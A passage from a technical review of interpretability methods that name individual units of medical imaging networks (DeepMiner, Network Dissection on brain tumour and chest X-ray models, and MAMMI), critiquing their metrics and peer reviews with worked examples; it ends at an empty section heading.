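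Wu and colleagues show four explanations, and the network was right in two of them. The explanation for one malignant lesion, which had a high-risk rating and was not obvious, correctly described it as a mass with spiculations. For a small benign mass, the named units included "mass with smooth edges" and "large isolated calcification".

The other two cases are errors. In one, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the unit that most influenced this answer detects "calcified vessels", a benign finding. That unit responded where the class activation map showed evidence of malignancy. In the other, the network classified a malignant calcification as benign, and the name of the fifth most influential unit included the words "very suspicious".

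In both cases, the unit's name suggests one classification, but the unit pushes the network toward the opposite one. Wu and colleagues think that in the first case the network identified something benign and then misjudged it. Alternatively, the name may be incomplete, and the unit may respond to something else that often accompanies cancer. Or calcified vessels may have been weak evidence of cancer in the training data. There is some evidence that a network can use benign findings in this way. In *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai Mammographic Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (2025), radiologists reviewed the calcification features of Mirai, a network that predicts breast cancer risk, and confirmed that it uses benign calcifications. A developer can use DeepMiner's explanation to notice such a conflict, but not to determine which of these accounts is right.

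### Comparing the explanations with DDSM's reports

Wu and colleagues also measured how well the units' names agreed with the radiologists' reports in DDSM, which are short keyword descriptions of each abnormality. They used the Greedy Matching Score, which turns each word into a vector with Word2Vec, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. On examinations held back for this purpose, the name of the most influential unit scored 0.627 on average, and the names of the top eight units scored 0.533.

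These numbers are hard to interpret. Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so opposites often get similar vectors. Suppose a unit's name is "malignant pleomorphic calcifications" and the report contains "benign pleomorphic calcifications". Two of the three words match exactly and score 1. If the similarity of "malignant" and "benign" is 0.7, the average is 0.9, even though the name and the report differ on malignancy, which matters most to the patient.

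Wu and colleagues don't give a chance baseline, which could be found by scoring the same names against the reports of randomly chosen other patients. This would show how much of the 0.627 comes from a vocabulary that all the reports share. They conclude that DeepMiner finds phenomena similar to those that radiologists already identify. The example units make this plausible, but the matching scores add little evidence for it.

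### Naming units while reading mammograms

DeepMiner needs experts to finish naming the units before anyone can use the explanations. Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, judged this impractical in a clinic. They also considered having a segmentation model outline the concepts, but training one for medical images would take more densely labelled data than is generally available.

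Lu and Perer's own data, from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, illustrate the problem. Radiologists had drawn white ellipses around suspicious regions, but an ellipse doesn't show which pixels inside it belong to the finding or whether the finding is a mass or a calcification. Lu and Perer used these regions to train a version of VGG-16 to separate suspicious patches from normal ones. It reached an AUC of 0.943 on a test set with equal numbers of both. This AUC is not comparable with the DDSM results.

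Their system lets a radiologist name a few units at a time during ordinary reading. The radiologist opens a patch that the network has flagged and outlines a feature of interest. The system compares the outlined region with the mask of every unit in the last convolutional layer. A unit's mask consists of the positions where its activation exceeds its own 99th percentile. Units whose masks have an IoU above 0.2 with the outlined region appear as enlarged dots on a scatter plot. Dots lie close together if their units tend to respond strongly to the same images.

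The radiologist can click on a dot to see the images that most activate that unit. This check is necessary because a unit can overlap with the drawn region by coincidence, or because it responds to something else in the same place. If the images consistently show one thing, the radiologist picks a name from a menu or adds a new one. The radiologist can also name a group of units at once.

The overlap threshold can also exclude the right unit. A unit whose mask is more than five times the size of the drawn region falls below the 0.2 threshold, even if the mask covers the whole region. Activation maps are coarse, so a radiologist who tightly outlines a single speck of calcium might miss the unit that detects it. A looser outline around a whole cluster would work better.

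Once some units have names, the system produces two reports, both bar charts. The activation report takes the maximum activation of each named unit on the current image and averages these values over units that share a name. The overlap report averages the IoU between the units' masks and the region the radiologist has drawn. If the image shows a calcification, the bar for "calcification" should be the tallest in both.

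The activation report could mislead when units have different activation ranges. Suppose the units for masses usually peak at 3 and those for calcifications at 300. On a mammogram with an obvious mass and almost no calcium, the averages might be 2.8 and 20, so the chart would show a much taller bar for calcification. Lu and Perer don't describe any rescaling that would prevent this. The overlap report avoids the problem because every unit has its own threshold, but it covers only the region the radiologist drew.

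Lu and Perer acknowledge that their prototype lacks extensive evaluation. They also suggest that radiologists could label patches instead of units, and that a new, more detailed classifier could learn from these labels. This might produce equally detailed reports with little effort. However, these reports would describe the findings in the image, so a developer who wants to know what the existing network has learned would still have to look at its units.

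### What naming by hand costs

None of these papers reports how long it takes to name a unit. If each unit takes two minutes, a reader would need two hours to name DeepMiner's 60 units and about 68 hours to name all 2,048 units in the layer. Retraining can change what many units detect, so at least some of the naming has to be repeated for a new version of the network.

Both ways of saving time can miss important units. DeepMiner selects the units that are most often influential. A unit that decides the classification of one rare kind of cancer may never reach the top 20, because few images in the test set show that cancer. Lu and Perer's system starts from regions that a radiologist already considers important, so it is unlikely to find a unit that responds to something radiologists overlook. The 2018 researchers hoped to discover this kind of unit.

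### Whether readers would agree on a name

People are good at finding similarities between unrelated pictures. An expert asked to say what dozens of breast patches show may well come up with an answer even if the patches were chosen at random. Neither 2018 study included random sets of patches as a control, so it is unknown how many of these the experts would have named. The choice of units in the first study may also have made naming easier, since patches that mostly contain cancer already have something in common.

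Both studies also leave out how often the readers agreed. DeepMiner's 45 named units are those that at least one of the two experts could name. Both experts may have named all 45, or one may have named 23 and the other a different 22. Where both named a unit, the paper doesn't show whether they gave it the same name.

Two experts could disagree about whether a unit detects dense tissue or normal tissue in the same way that readers disagree about breast density in ordinary mammograms. In *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density and parenchymal pattern*, two readers rated the breast density of 384 women. One put 40% of them in the two densest categories, and the other put 28% there. Both readers put the same 28% in those categories, so nearly everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one. The readers seem to have seen the same thing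 but used different thresholds for calling it dense.

Agreement on the form of a lesion can be much worse. *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma Show No Obvious Associations* reports that two radiologists fully agreed on the appearance of only 33 of 141 tumours (23.4%). Agreement rose to 68.1% when the researchers ignored the shape of the edges and asked only whether there was a mass. All the patients had invasive lobular carcinoma, and agreement may be better for other types of breast cancer. Agreement was also lowest for edges in an ultrasound study, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon in the Assessment of Breast Masses*. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for a mass's orientation but only 0.33 for its margin.

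Several of the published unit names depend on this feature, including "masses with spiculated edge" and "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins". A second radiologist would probably accept "mass" for these units more readily than the full name. But naming a unit differs somewhat from reading one image. Seeing dozens of patches might make a shared edge pattern easier to recognise than in a single lesion, while letting radiologists write any name leaves more room for disagreement than a fixed list of categories.

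## Matching units to expert-drawn masks in brain scans and chest X-rays

The 2018 mammogram researchers asked experts to name units because nobody had outlined the ordinary tissue in their images. Some collections of brain scans and chest X-rays have outlines, and two groups used them for Network Dissection before CLIP-Dissect existed. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* (Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi, 2020) studied networks that outline brain tumours. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that read chest X-rays.

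### Brain tumours

Natekar and colleagues used BraTS 2018, a public collection of MRI scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each scan contains four images of the same brain, taken with different settings that make different tissues stand out. The masks cover three nested regions. The smallest is the enhancing tumour, which takes up an injected contrast dye. The tumour core adds dead tissue and tumour that doesn't take up the dye. The whole tumour also includes the oedema, the swelling around the core.

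The target networks are segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of giving one answer per image. The researchers trained three of them on two-dimensional slices. DenseUnet and ResUnet are U-Nets, in which an encoder shrinks the image, a decoder enlarges it again, and skip connections carry fine detail from one to the other. SimUnet resembles ResUnet but lacks these shortcuts. The Dice score measures how well a network's outline agrees with the expert's: it is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. On 48 held-out scans, the networks scored as follows:

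| Region | DenseUnet | ResUnet | SimUnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
| Tumour core | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.693 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.523 |

For a single pair of outlines, a Dice score of $D$ equals an IoU of $D/(2-D)$, so a Dice score of 0.830 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.71. A unit that copied DenseUnet's final outline of the whole tumour would therefore have an IoU of roughly 0.71, far above the 0.04 that counts as a match in the original Network Dissection.

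Natekar and colleagues made three changes to the method. They marked the top 1% of each unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%. They removed isolated specks from each unit's mask and kept only the largest connected region inside the brain. They also calculated IoU only for concepts with an expert mask and identified all other concepts by eye.

They chose 1% partly because it gave the best Dice scores against the experts' masks, so the same masks were used to help set the threshold and to evaluate the result. This probably inflates the scores only slightly, but the clean-up could have a much larger effect. Suppose a tumour covers 400 pixels, and a unit marks 300 of them plus a separate patch of 250 pixels on the other side of the brain. The IoU is 300/650, or 0.46. The clean-up deletes the separate patch, which was the evidence that the unit also responds to something else, and the IoU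 rises to 300/400, or 0.75.

In ResUnet, one unit's mask matched the whole tumour, another seemed to match the oedema, and a third covered white and grey matter. The other two networks had similar units. The paper prints IoU scores beside example images but doesn't report how many units were tested, how many matched a concept, or the cut-off value for calling a unit a detector. The examples therefore show that such units exist, but not how common they are. The supplement shows many units from one layer, but only for a single input image, so readers can't check whether each unit responds to the same tissue in other patients.

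### What it means to train on the masks

Bau and colleagues found lamp detectors in a scene classification network that had never been shown an outline of a lamp. A tumour segmentation network learns from outlines of tumours, and BraTS supplied both the training masks and the masks used to name the units. The last layer computes its output from the maps just before it, so some of those maps almost have to resemble tumour regions. Naming one of them "tumour core" is a little like naming the output unit for sea lions "sea lion". Such a match is a reasonable check that the method works, but weak evidence that the network developed a concept of its own.

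The whole tumour is a slightly different case, because BraTS labels its parts separately. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi listed it among the concepts with no explicit label in the 2019 version of their paper, but not in the 2020 version. Still, a unit that detects the whole tumour only combines regions that the network learned to outline.

The white and grey matter unit is more interesting because BraTS has no mask for either tissue, but this also means its name has no score. White and grey matter make up most of the brain outside the tumour, so "brain tissue without tumour" would also fit the unit. Detecting such tissue would clearly help a network that has to separate tumour from everything else.

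The threshold also makes this name puzzling, because it lets a unit mark only 1% of all positions across the dataset. If white and grey matter fill 20% of each slice, the unit can cover them completely on at most one slice in twenty. Either the unit responds this way only on certain slices, and the name omits what those slices have in common, or the researchers made this mask differently than the paper describes.

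The researchers could have computed an IoU for this unit using masks from software that separates white from grey matter in MRI scans. Such software existed well before 2020, although tumours can cause errors in its masks. The researchers could also have applied the same threshold to the raw images. Oedema is already bright under one of the four MRI settings, so a unit that passes that brightness along could match the oedema mask without detecting anything more specific.

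Natekar and colleagues tried to see what individual units detect by generating synthetic images that activate them strongly. The unconstrained images were noisy, so they added constraints, including one that pulls each image towards the average scan. The constrained images had clearer shapes, but strengthening the pull towards the average scan made them more elliptical, roughly like a brain. A brain-like image could therefore come from the constraint instead of the unit. The researchers warn that the images may not faithfully show what a unit detects.

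### Chest X-rays

Khakzar and colleagues' networks never learned from outlines, so finding a match between a unit and a mask is more informative. All of them used the same architecture, DenseNet-121, with three kinds of training:

| Training images | What the network predicts |
|---|---|
| CheXpert | Which of several findings are present |
| BrixIA | Severity of COVID-19, as one score from 0 to 18 or as six regional scores from 0 to 3 |
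| CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray8 and BrixIA combined | Healthy or unhealthy |

The concepts came from NIH ChestX-ray8, which has rectangular boxes around eight kinds of finding, and Covid-CXR, a COVID-19 dataset with pixel outlines of 14 concepts, including findings, parts of the lungs and medical apparatus. Together they have at most 22 distinct concepts, compared with 1,197 in Broden.

Khakzar and colleagues kept the original settings, a 0.5% threshold and an IoU cut-off of 0.04, but added up the areas only over images that contain the concept. A unit's responses on other images therefore don't count against the name. This matters most for small findings. Suppose a unit marks 50 pixels of small bright spots on each of 100 X-rays. Five of the X-rays show a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, marked by a 50-pixel box, and 10 of the unit's pixels fall inside each box. The IoU is 50/450, or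 about 0.11, over those five X-rays, which is above the cut-off. Over all 100 it is 50/5,200, or about 0.01, which is below it.

- Over the five nodule images, the shared area is 50 pixels and the combined area is 450, so the IoU is 0.11 and the unit counts as a nodule detector.
- Over all 100 images, the combined area grows to 5,200 pixels, so the IoU is below 0.01 and the unit fails.

The paper notes that the cut-off affects the number of detectors, and uses this number mainly to compare networks, as Bau and colleagues did.

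### What training changed

The clearest result, on rare findings, comes from Khakzar and colleagues, who trained two networks on CheXpert, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that gives positive cases more weight. If 3 of 100 images in a batch show a finding, the weight is 97/3, so missing the finding in one of those 3 counts about 32 times as much as it would with the usual loss.

The network trained with the usual loss had 65 detectors, and the one trained with the weighted loss had 100. The second network had three times as many detectors for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, and significantly more for pneumonia. About 2.7% of the images were positive for pneumonia and 6.6% for consolidation, assuming the paper's "0.027%" and "0.066%" are fractions with a stray percent sign. The weighted loss didn't improve classification, as measured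 by AUC or F1. The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, so some of the difference between 65 and 100 may be due to chance.

The COVID-19 experiments tested whether a network can learn findings from severity scores alone. Networks that predicted six regional scores had more detectors than those that predicted a single total. Pretraining on CheXpert instead of ImageNet photographs also increased the number of detectors, especially in networks that predicted only the total.

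Networks that started from CheXpert had already learned from labels for these findings, so those that started from ImageNet are a fairer test. With regional scores, the number of detectors was higher during training than at the start. With only a total score, a network that hadn't started from CheXpert had difficulty learning the concepts. A network therefore seems to learn some findings from severity scores if the scores also indicate where the disease is. During training, detectors for consolidation and ground-glass opacity (a hazy paleness in the lung) became more common, while detectors for the left lung became rarer.

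The least informative labels were "healthy" and "unhealthy". The network trained on them with the usual loss had few detectors, mostly for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or the cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it). The network trained with the weighted loss had many detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis (a partly or fully collapsed lung), though still fewer than the networks trained on specific findings.

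Khakzar and colleagues conclude that cardiomegaly is easy for a network to pick up, but these units may just detect hearts. Suppose a typical cardiomegaly box covers 15% of the image. A unit then reaches an IoU of 0.04 if it marks 0.6% of the image, all inside the box. The activation threshold already lets each unit mark 0.5% of the image on average, so a heart detector that responds only slightly more to large hearts could be labeled "cardiomegaly".

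### Explaining a severity score

To explain a single prediction, Khakzar and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to rank units by their contribution to it. This method raises a unit's activation from zero to its actual value, averages the output's sensitivity to the activation along the way, and multiplies that average by the actual value. The researchers did this at every position and added up the absolute values.

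In the paper's examples of severe COVID-19, the top unit was always one that the method had named "consolidation", which makes medical sense. But the network was pretrained on CheXpert, so it may have learned to detect consolidation from CheXpert's labels before it was trained on severity scores.

Ranking units by absolute value also hides the direction of their contributions. If one unit raises the severity score by 4 and another lowers it by 5, the unit that lowers it ranks first. A reader might then take that unit's name as a reason for the high score. DeepMiner's measure of influence keeps the sign of the weight, so a unit that lowers the score for a class can't rank above one that raises it.

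### Why a box is a poor mask

A box includes tissue around the finding, so scoring units against boxes can favor a less precise unit. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around the lung and often forms a thin crescent along the chest wall. Suppose this crescent fills a fifth of its box. A unit that marks exactly the crescent has an IoU of 0.2 with the box, while a unit that marks the entire box, including ribs and healthy lung, has an IoU of 1.

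When a unit's mask is much smaller than the box, as it usually is, IoU may not separate good detectors from bad ones. A unit that marks fifty pixels on the crescent gets the same IoU as one that marks fifty pixels on ribs elsewhere in the box.

Mixing boxes with outlines can also determine which of two similar names a unit gets. "Consolidation" comes from the outlined dataset and "infiltration", a vaguer word for abnormal paleness in the lung, from the boxed one. Suppose a unit responds equally to both and marks 40 pixels of pale lung in every image. If a typical outline covers 200 pixels and a typical box covers 400, the IoU is 0.20 for consolidation and 0.10 for infiltration. The unit is named "consolidation" only because that dataset's annotators drew more tightly. Khakzar and colleagues show examples of both kinds of detector, and the detectors' names and scores don't rule out this effect.

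Cardiomegaly means that the heart is large relative to the chest. Even a perfect outline of the heart would show where it is but not that it is enlarged. Testing whether a unit detects cardiomegaly would require comparing its responses to enlarged and normal hearts.

### Why a short list gives wrong names

Kopf and colleagues point out that Network Dissection can only use names from its labelled dataset. A list of at most 22 names leaves out many things visible in a chest X-ray. Neither dataset has masks for ribs, collarbones or the diaphragm (the muscle below the lungs).

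A unit that responds to the curve of the diaphragm can be misnamed "effusion". Effusions usually collect just above the diaphragm, so boxes around them will often include part of that curve. If the overlap is above 0.04 and no other concept scores higher, the method gives the unit that name. A clinician might not think to check it because it is plausible for a network trained on lung disease, whereas a name like "stars" for a calcification unit is obviously wrong.

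If the overlap is below 0.04, the unit gets no name and doesn't count as a detector, even though a radiologist might immediately recognise what it detects, as the mammogram readers did with the pectoralis muscle. The number of detectors therefore depends on the list of masks as well as the network. For example, adding masks for ribs could raise the count with the same network.

Khakzar and colleagues' method scored no hits in a later comparison by Kim, Ahn and Kim (2024) in *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain*.

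### Masks that have appeared since

Better masks for chest X-rays now exist. In CheXlocalize, radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on CheXpert images, which avoids the problem with boxes. CheXmask provides automatically generated outlines of the lungs and heart for several large public collections. Segmentation models trained on simulated X-rays, made by projecting CT scans, can outline over a hundred structures, including individual ribs.

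Masks of normal anatomy would help most with the short list of concepts. A unit that detects the diaphragm could be called "diaphragm", and heart outlines on healthy patients would show whether a supposed cardiomegaly unit responds to every heart. These masks can be wrong in diseased areas, though. A segmentation model trained mainly on clear lungs may leave out the part of a lung that an effusion has turned white, and a unit that responds there would then seem to miss the lung.

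*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a method called POEM that already uses a model to draw the masks for Network Dissection. But no published study seems to have used the newer chest X-ray masks to name units.

Little later work on brain tumours has taken this approach either. Munroe and colleagues' review of 75 neuroimaging studies lists only two that analysed a segmentation network's units or weights, the one by Natekar and colleagues and a follow-up by Kori and colleagues. Working with a radiologist, Kori and colleagues traced how information passes from edge detectors in early layers to tumour detectors in later ones. *Demystifying Deep Learning-based Brain Tumor Segmentation with 3D UNets and Explainable AI* (2025) compared three segmentation networks using heatmaps and attention maps instead of unit names.

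In *Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis*, Engstler, Keicher and colleagues later used Network Dissection to find units whose activity correlates strongly with a positive prediction, and built a system that shows users what those units respond to. For chest X-rays, Kim and colleagues consider pixel-level outlines too expensive to rely on. They took the names from radiologists' reports and used boxes from the ChestX-Det dataset only to illustrate their results.

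## Words from chest X-ray reports: MAMMI

Kim and colleagues took names for units from chest X-ray reports. Their method, MAMMI (Mask-free Medical Model Interpretation), uses a list of words, a set of X-rays without outlines, and a vision-language model that can compare the two.

The target network was a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14, a version of the NIH collection with labels for 14 findings. The network has 1,024 units in its last hidden layer and 14 output units, one per finding. MAMMI works in four steps.

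1. It collects the nouns from a large set of radiology reports.
2. For each unit, it selects the X-rays that activate the unit almost as strongly as the strongest one does.
3. It scores every noun by how well it fits the selected X-rays.
4. It names the unit after the best noun, and also keeps any other noun that scores at least 95% as high.

### From reports to a word list

The reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Kim and colleagues extracted the nouns automatically with TextBlob, a general-purpose text-processing library, and ended up with 1,361 words. An invented report shows what such a filter keeps:

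> The heart is mildly enlarged. The left costophrenic angle is blunted, probably by a small pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. The central line tip has not moved since yesterday.

The nouns are "heart", "blunting", "angle", "effusion", "pneumothorax", "tip", "line" and "yesterday". The list includes "pneumothorax" even though the patient has none. This does not affect MAMMI, which uses the reports only as a source of words and ignores which X-ray each word came from. Negation matters more for the labelling model, which learns from sentences that contain it.

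The filter's main drawback is that it breaks up phrases. The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, and fluid that collects there blunts it, but "angle" alone could refer to many other things. Air in the lungs is normal, while "free air" under the diaphragm can mean a perforated bowel, and a list of single nouns would include only "air" in either case.

Two of the paper's three reviewers questioned the word list, according to the peer reviews published by MICCAI, the medical imaging conference where the paper appeared. Kim and colleagues replied that they were naming units in deep layers, which represent high-level objects that nouns can describe, and that other layers could use other lists. They added that each concept is a single word, but a unit can have several concepts. A reviewer objected that several one-word concepts are not the same as one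 multi-word term. This seems right, because a unit named "thickening" and "pleura" might detect thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lung, or it might detect two separate things.

The reviewers also asked whether clinicians had checked the list. The reply explains how TextBlob extracted the nouns but doesn't mention a check. Words such as "yesterday" can't describe anything visible in a single X-ray, and a radiologist could have removed them from a list of this length in an afternoon.

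### Choosing images when a disease is rare

CLIP-Dissect uses a fixed number of 100 images per unit, which is too many for rare chest findings. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2019) reports that of the 112,120 X-rays in ChestX-ray14, 19,894 (17.7%) are labelled "infiltration" and only 227 (0.2%) "hernia". A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 890 infiltrations and 10 hernias. Collecting 100 hernias would take about 49,000 X-rays.

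A hypothetical unit has activations between 9.4 and 10 on the 10 X-rays with a hernia in such a sample, and at most 4 on the rest. In this example, the word "hernia" scores 0.30 on X-rays with a hernia and 0.02 on the others, while "heart" scores 0.10 on every X-ray because every chest contains a heart.

| Images used | Average for "hernia" | Average for "heart" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | (10 × 0.30 + 90 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.048 | 0.10 | heart |
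| Only the 10 with a hernia | 0.30 | 0.10 | hernia |

Always using the 10 strongest images would solve the problem for this unit but create another for common findings. A unit that detects infiltration may have hundreds of strong examples, and 10 of them are a small sample that could easily share some accidental feature. MAMMI therefore lets the number vary. It keeps the images whose activation exceeds a threshold based on the unit's own range:

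$$\tau=\max-(1-\alpha)(\max-\min)$$

Here max and min are the unit's highest and lowest activations over the probing set, and Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.93. If activations run from 0 to 10, the threshold is 10 − 0.07 × 10 = 9.3, which keeps exactly the 10 hernias in the example.

Using the range instead of 93% of the maximum matters for output units, whose raw scores can be negative. Suppose the output for a rare finding runs from −9 to −1. Then 93% of the maximum is −0.93, which no image reaches. The range formula gives −1 − 0.07 × 8 = −1.56. This threshold can never exceed the maximum, so it always keeps at least the strongest image.

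Sometimes the threshold keeps only one image. If a unit reaches 10 on one X-ray and at most 9.2 on all others, its name depends on a single patient. Even ten images may come from fewer than ten patients, because the 112,120 X-rays in ChestX-ray14 come from only 30,805 people. The threshold also helps only if the unit clearly prefers the rare finding. No selection rule can help if the sample doesn't contain the finding, and a random sample of 500 X-rays has about a 36% chance of containing no hernia.

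### Scoring the words

MAMMI's scoring rule comes from a method for photographs by the same three researchers, which Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, call adaptive cosine similarity. The labelling model turns each selected image into a vector $v_o$ and each word into a vector $t_j$. It also turns a blank template, such as "a photo of" with nothing after it, into a vector $t_{\mathrm{tem}}$. The score of word $j$ over $n$ images is

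$$s_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\bigl[\cos(v_o,t_j)-\cos(v_o,t_{\mathrm{tem}})\bigr]$$

The subtraction removes the part of the similarity that comes from the template rather than the word. On photographs, it raised the F1 score, which balances finding the right names against adding wrong ones, from 0.3361 to 0.4197. Ahn and colleagues explain that the subtraction makes the concepts less uniform, so the method can find more distinct ones.

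The formula suggests a narrower explanation. The template's similarity to an image is the same for every word, so subtracting it lowers all the words' scores equally and can't change their order. The subtraction can only change how many words pass the 95% cut. In this invented example, the template's average similarity to a unit's images is 0.20.

| Word | Similarity | Passes 95% of 0.30 (0.285)? | After subtraction | Passes 95% of 0.10 (0.095)? |
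|---|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 0.30 | yes | 0.10 | yes |
| fluid | 0.29 | yes | 0.09 | no |
| pneumothorax | 0.28 | no | 0.08 | no |

"Effusion" scores highest with or without the subtraction, but the subtraction makes the cutoff stricter and removes "fluid". The higher F1 score on photographs probably comes from dropping extra names like this, since the best name for each unit stays the same. If every word fits the images less well than the blank template, all the scores are negative. A best score of −0.10 would then give a cutoff of −0.095, which no word reaches, so the formula as written would leave the unit without a name.

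CLIP-Dissect's base rate varies from word to word and penalises words that fit most units. MAMMI's score has no such penalty, so a word like "lung", which fits nearly every chest X-ray to some degree, keeps its full score and can score highest whenever more specific words fit only moderately well.

Ahn and colleagues chose the 95% cutoff by testing different values on photographs. As they lowered the cutoff from 100%, the F1 score rose at first because more correct names passed, peaked at about 95%, and then fell because more wrong names passed.

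The rule's advantage over CLIP-Dissect on photographs depended on the word list. This table shows how often the names chosen for output units exactly matched the class label.

| Classifier | Word list | WWW | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | the 1,000 class names | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Broden, about 1,200 concepts | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | WordNet, about 80,000 nouns | 0.645 | 0.456 |
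| Scenes (Places365) | the 365 class names | 0.660 | 0.723 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Broden, about 1,200 concepts | 0.255 | 0.329 |
| Scenes (Places365) | WordNet, about 80,000 nouns | 0.142 | 0.104 |

WWW did better than CLIP-Dissect with the huge list for both classifiers. With Broden, which is about as long as MAMMI's list, WWW had fewer exact matches, but its names were closer to the labels on average. These results gave no strong reason to expect WWW to have more exact matches than CLIP-Dissect on chest X-rays.

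### Which parts of MAMMI made a difference

Kim and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and checked the names it gave the 14 output units. The word list had the clearest effect. With general vocabularies of 20,000 and 80,000 words, the method named none of them correctly.

A list of 80,000 words almost certainly contains "hernia" and "pneumonia", so missing words are probably not the main reason. More likely, the labelling model can't rank so many irrelevant words. Training on radiology reports wouldn't teach a model what an accordion looks like, so the similarity it computes between "accordion" and an X-ray is more or less arbitrary. Among tens of thousands of such words, a few will score very high by chance.

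One reviewer pointed out that both rejected lists are completely non-medical. The comparison shows that MAMMI needs medical words, but not that nouns from reports are the best choice. A better test would have compared those nouns with another medical list, such as a radiology lexicon or the phrases from the same reports.

The choice of labelling model also mattered. Kim and colleagues tried three models that relate chest X-rays to text, and MedCLIP did better than CXR-RePaIR and MedKLIP, so a medical labelling model isn't automatically a good one for this task.

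The evidence for adaptive image selection is weaker. Adaptive selection raised the average similarity between the chosen names and the class labels from 0.8495 to 0.8599, which is within the stated error. But that error describes how much the 14 units differ from one another, and both averages cover the same 14 units, so comparing each unit's two scores would be a more sensitive test.

A similarity of 0.86 is also less impressive than it sounds, because wrong names can score high. In Ahn and colleagues' tests on photographs, Network Dissection found the exact label for 0.1% of output units, yet its names had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the labels. If wrong medical words also score about 0.72, then 0.86 is halfway between the score of a wrong name and a perfect score of 1.

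Adaptive selection increased the number of distinct concepts in the last hidden layer from 65 to 96. This is the larger effect, and it fits the argument about rare diseases, since a fixed number of images would give many units the same common words. But more distinct names are not necessarily more accurate. Giving each of the 1,024 units a random word from the list of 1,361 would produce about 720 distinct names, nearly all of them wrong.

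### Four names out of fourteen

MAMMI gave exactly the right name to four of the 14 output units, a hit rate of 0.2857. A version of FALCON adapted to chest X-rays also named four correctly, and an adapted CLIP-Dissect named one.

MAMMI's lead over CLIP-Dissect, four correct units to one, is small enough to be luck. If CLIP-Dissect's correct unit is among MAMMI's four, then only MAMMI is right on the other three. If each method had an equal chance of being the correct one on each of those three units, MAMMI would be right on all of them one time in eight.

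An exact match is a strict test, though. "Collapse" would count as a miss for atelectasis, although it means much the same. "Pleural thickening" is the only one of the 14 class names with two words, so a method limited to single words can get at most 13 exact matches. MAMMI still missed nine of the 13 findings with one-word names, even though output units should be the easiest to name.

One reviewer considered the comparison with other methods unfair because the methods used different concept sets. This applied especially to the method by Khakzar and colleagues, which could only choose from concepts with expert-drawn masks. Kim and colleagues replied that this method's shorter list also contained the correct labels, so its task was easier because it had fewer wrong answers to choose from. MAMMI also did better when it and Khakzar's method used the same list, and FALCON and CLIP-Dissect had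 used the nouns from MIMIC-CXR from the start. The reply answers the objection fairly well, although even with the same list, matching units to masks is a different task from matching them to words.

A reviewer also objected that the paper tests only one network on one dataset. The reply says that MAMMI can work with other architectures, and with other kinds of image if a suitable labelling model and word list exist. That is plausible, but the reviewer had asked for experiments.

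### Tuning the method on its own test

The most serious objection concerns $\alpha$, which controls how many images are kept. According to a reviewer, Kim and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same kind of similarity score that they then used as evidence of good explanations. Even if $\alpha$ made no real difference, some value would score slightly higher by chance, and this could easily explain an improvement of about 0.01 on 14 units.

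Kim and colleagues replied that they also used the F1 score, the hit rate and similarity according to a separate language model. These measures add less evidence than they might because they all compare the names of the same 14 output units with the same 14 labels, so a value of $\alpha$ that happens to suit these units is likely to improve several of them together. The count of distinct names in the hidden layer is more independent, but it doesn't measure whether the names are right.

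The reviewer also questioned whether an output unit's label is the right answer. The test relies on the unit for pneumothorax responding to a pneumothorax. Baltruschat and colleagues note that some of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in ChestX-ray14 show already treated patients with a drain in place. A network could learn to detect the drain instead. "Drain" would then be an accurate name for the unit, but the test would count it as a miss and give a higher score to a setting that changed the name to "pneumothorax".

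Kim and colleagues answered that they were interpreting a well-trained model. But a classifier that relies on drains can still have a good AUC if the test images also contain them. To find out whether the unit responds to drains, someone would have to compare its response to X-rays with a pneumothorax but no drain and to X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax.

This problem also affects how MAMMI explains individual predictions. It ranks units by an approximate Shapley value, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the output, and shows the names and activation maps of the most important ones. In WWW, this estimate is the unit's activation times the output's sensitivity to it, without the sign, so like Khakzar and colleagues' ranking, it doesn't show whether a unit raised or lowered the output. A reviewer noticed that the highlighted area in MAMMI's example was larger than the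 expert's box. Kim and colleagues replied that they had enlarged a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels and weren't trying to outline the finding. They also said they had analysed explanations for correct predictions. Explanations of errors would be more informative, since a developer would most want to know which units led the network to a wrong answer.

The three reviewers scored the paper 2, 3 and 4 out of 6, where 4 is the lowest score in favour of acceptance, and none changed their score after the reply. The reviewer who gave it 4 found the application valuable but thought that using vision-language models to name concepts was already well explored. Of the three meta-reviewers, who advise on the final decision, two were favourable and one recommended rejection.

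### Several names for one unit

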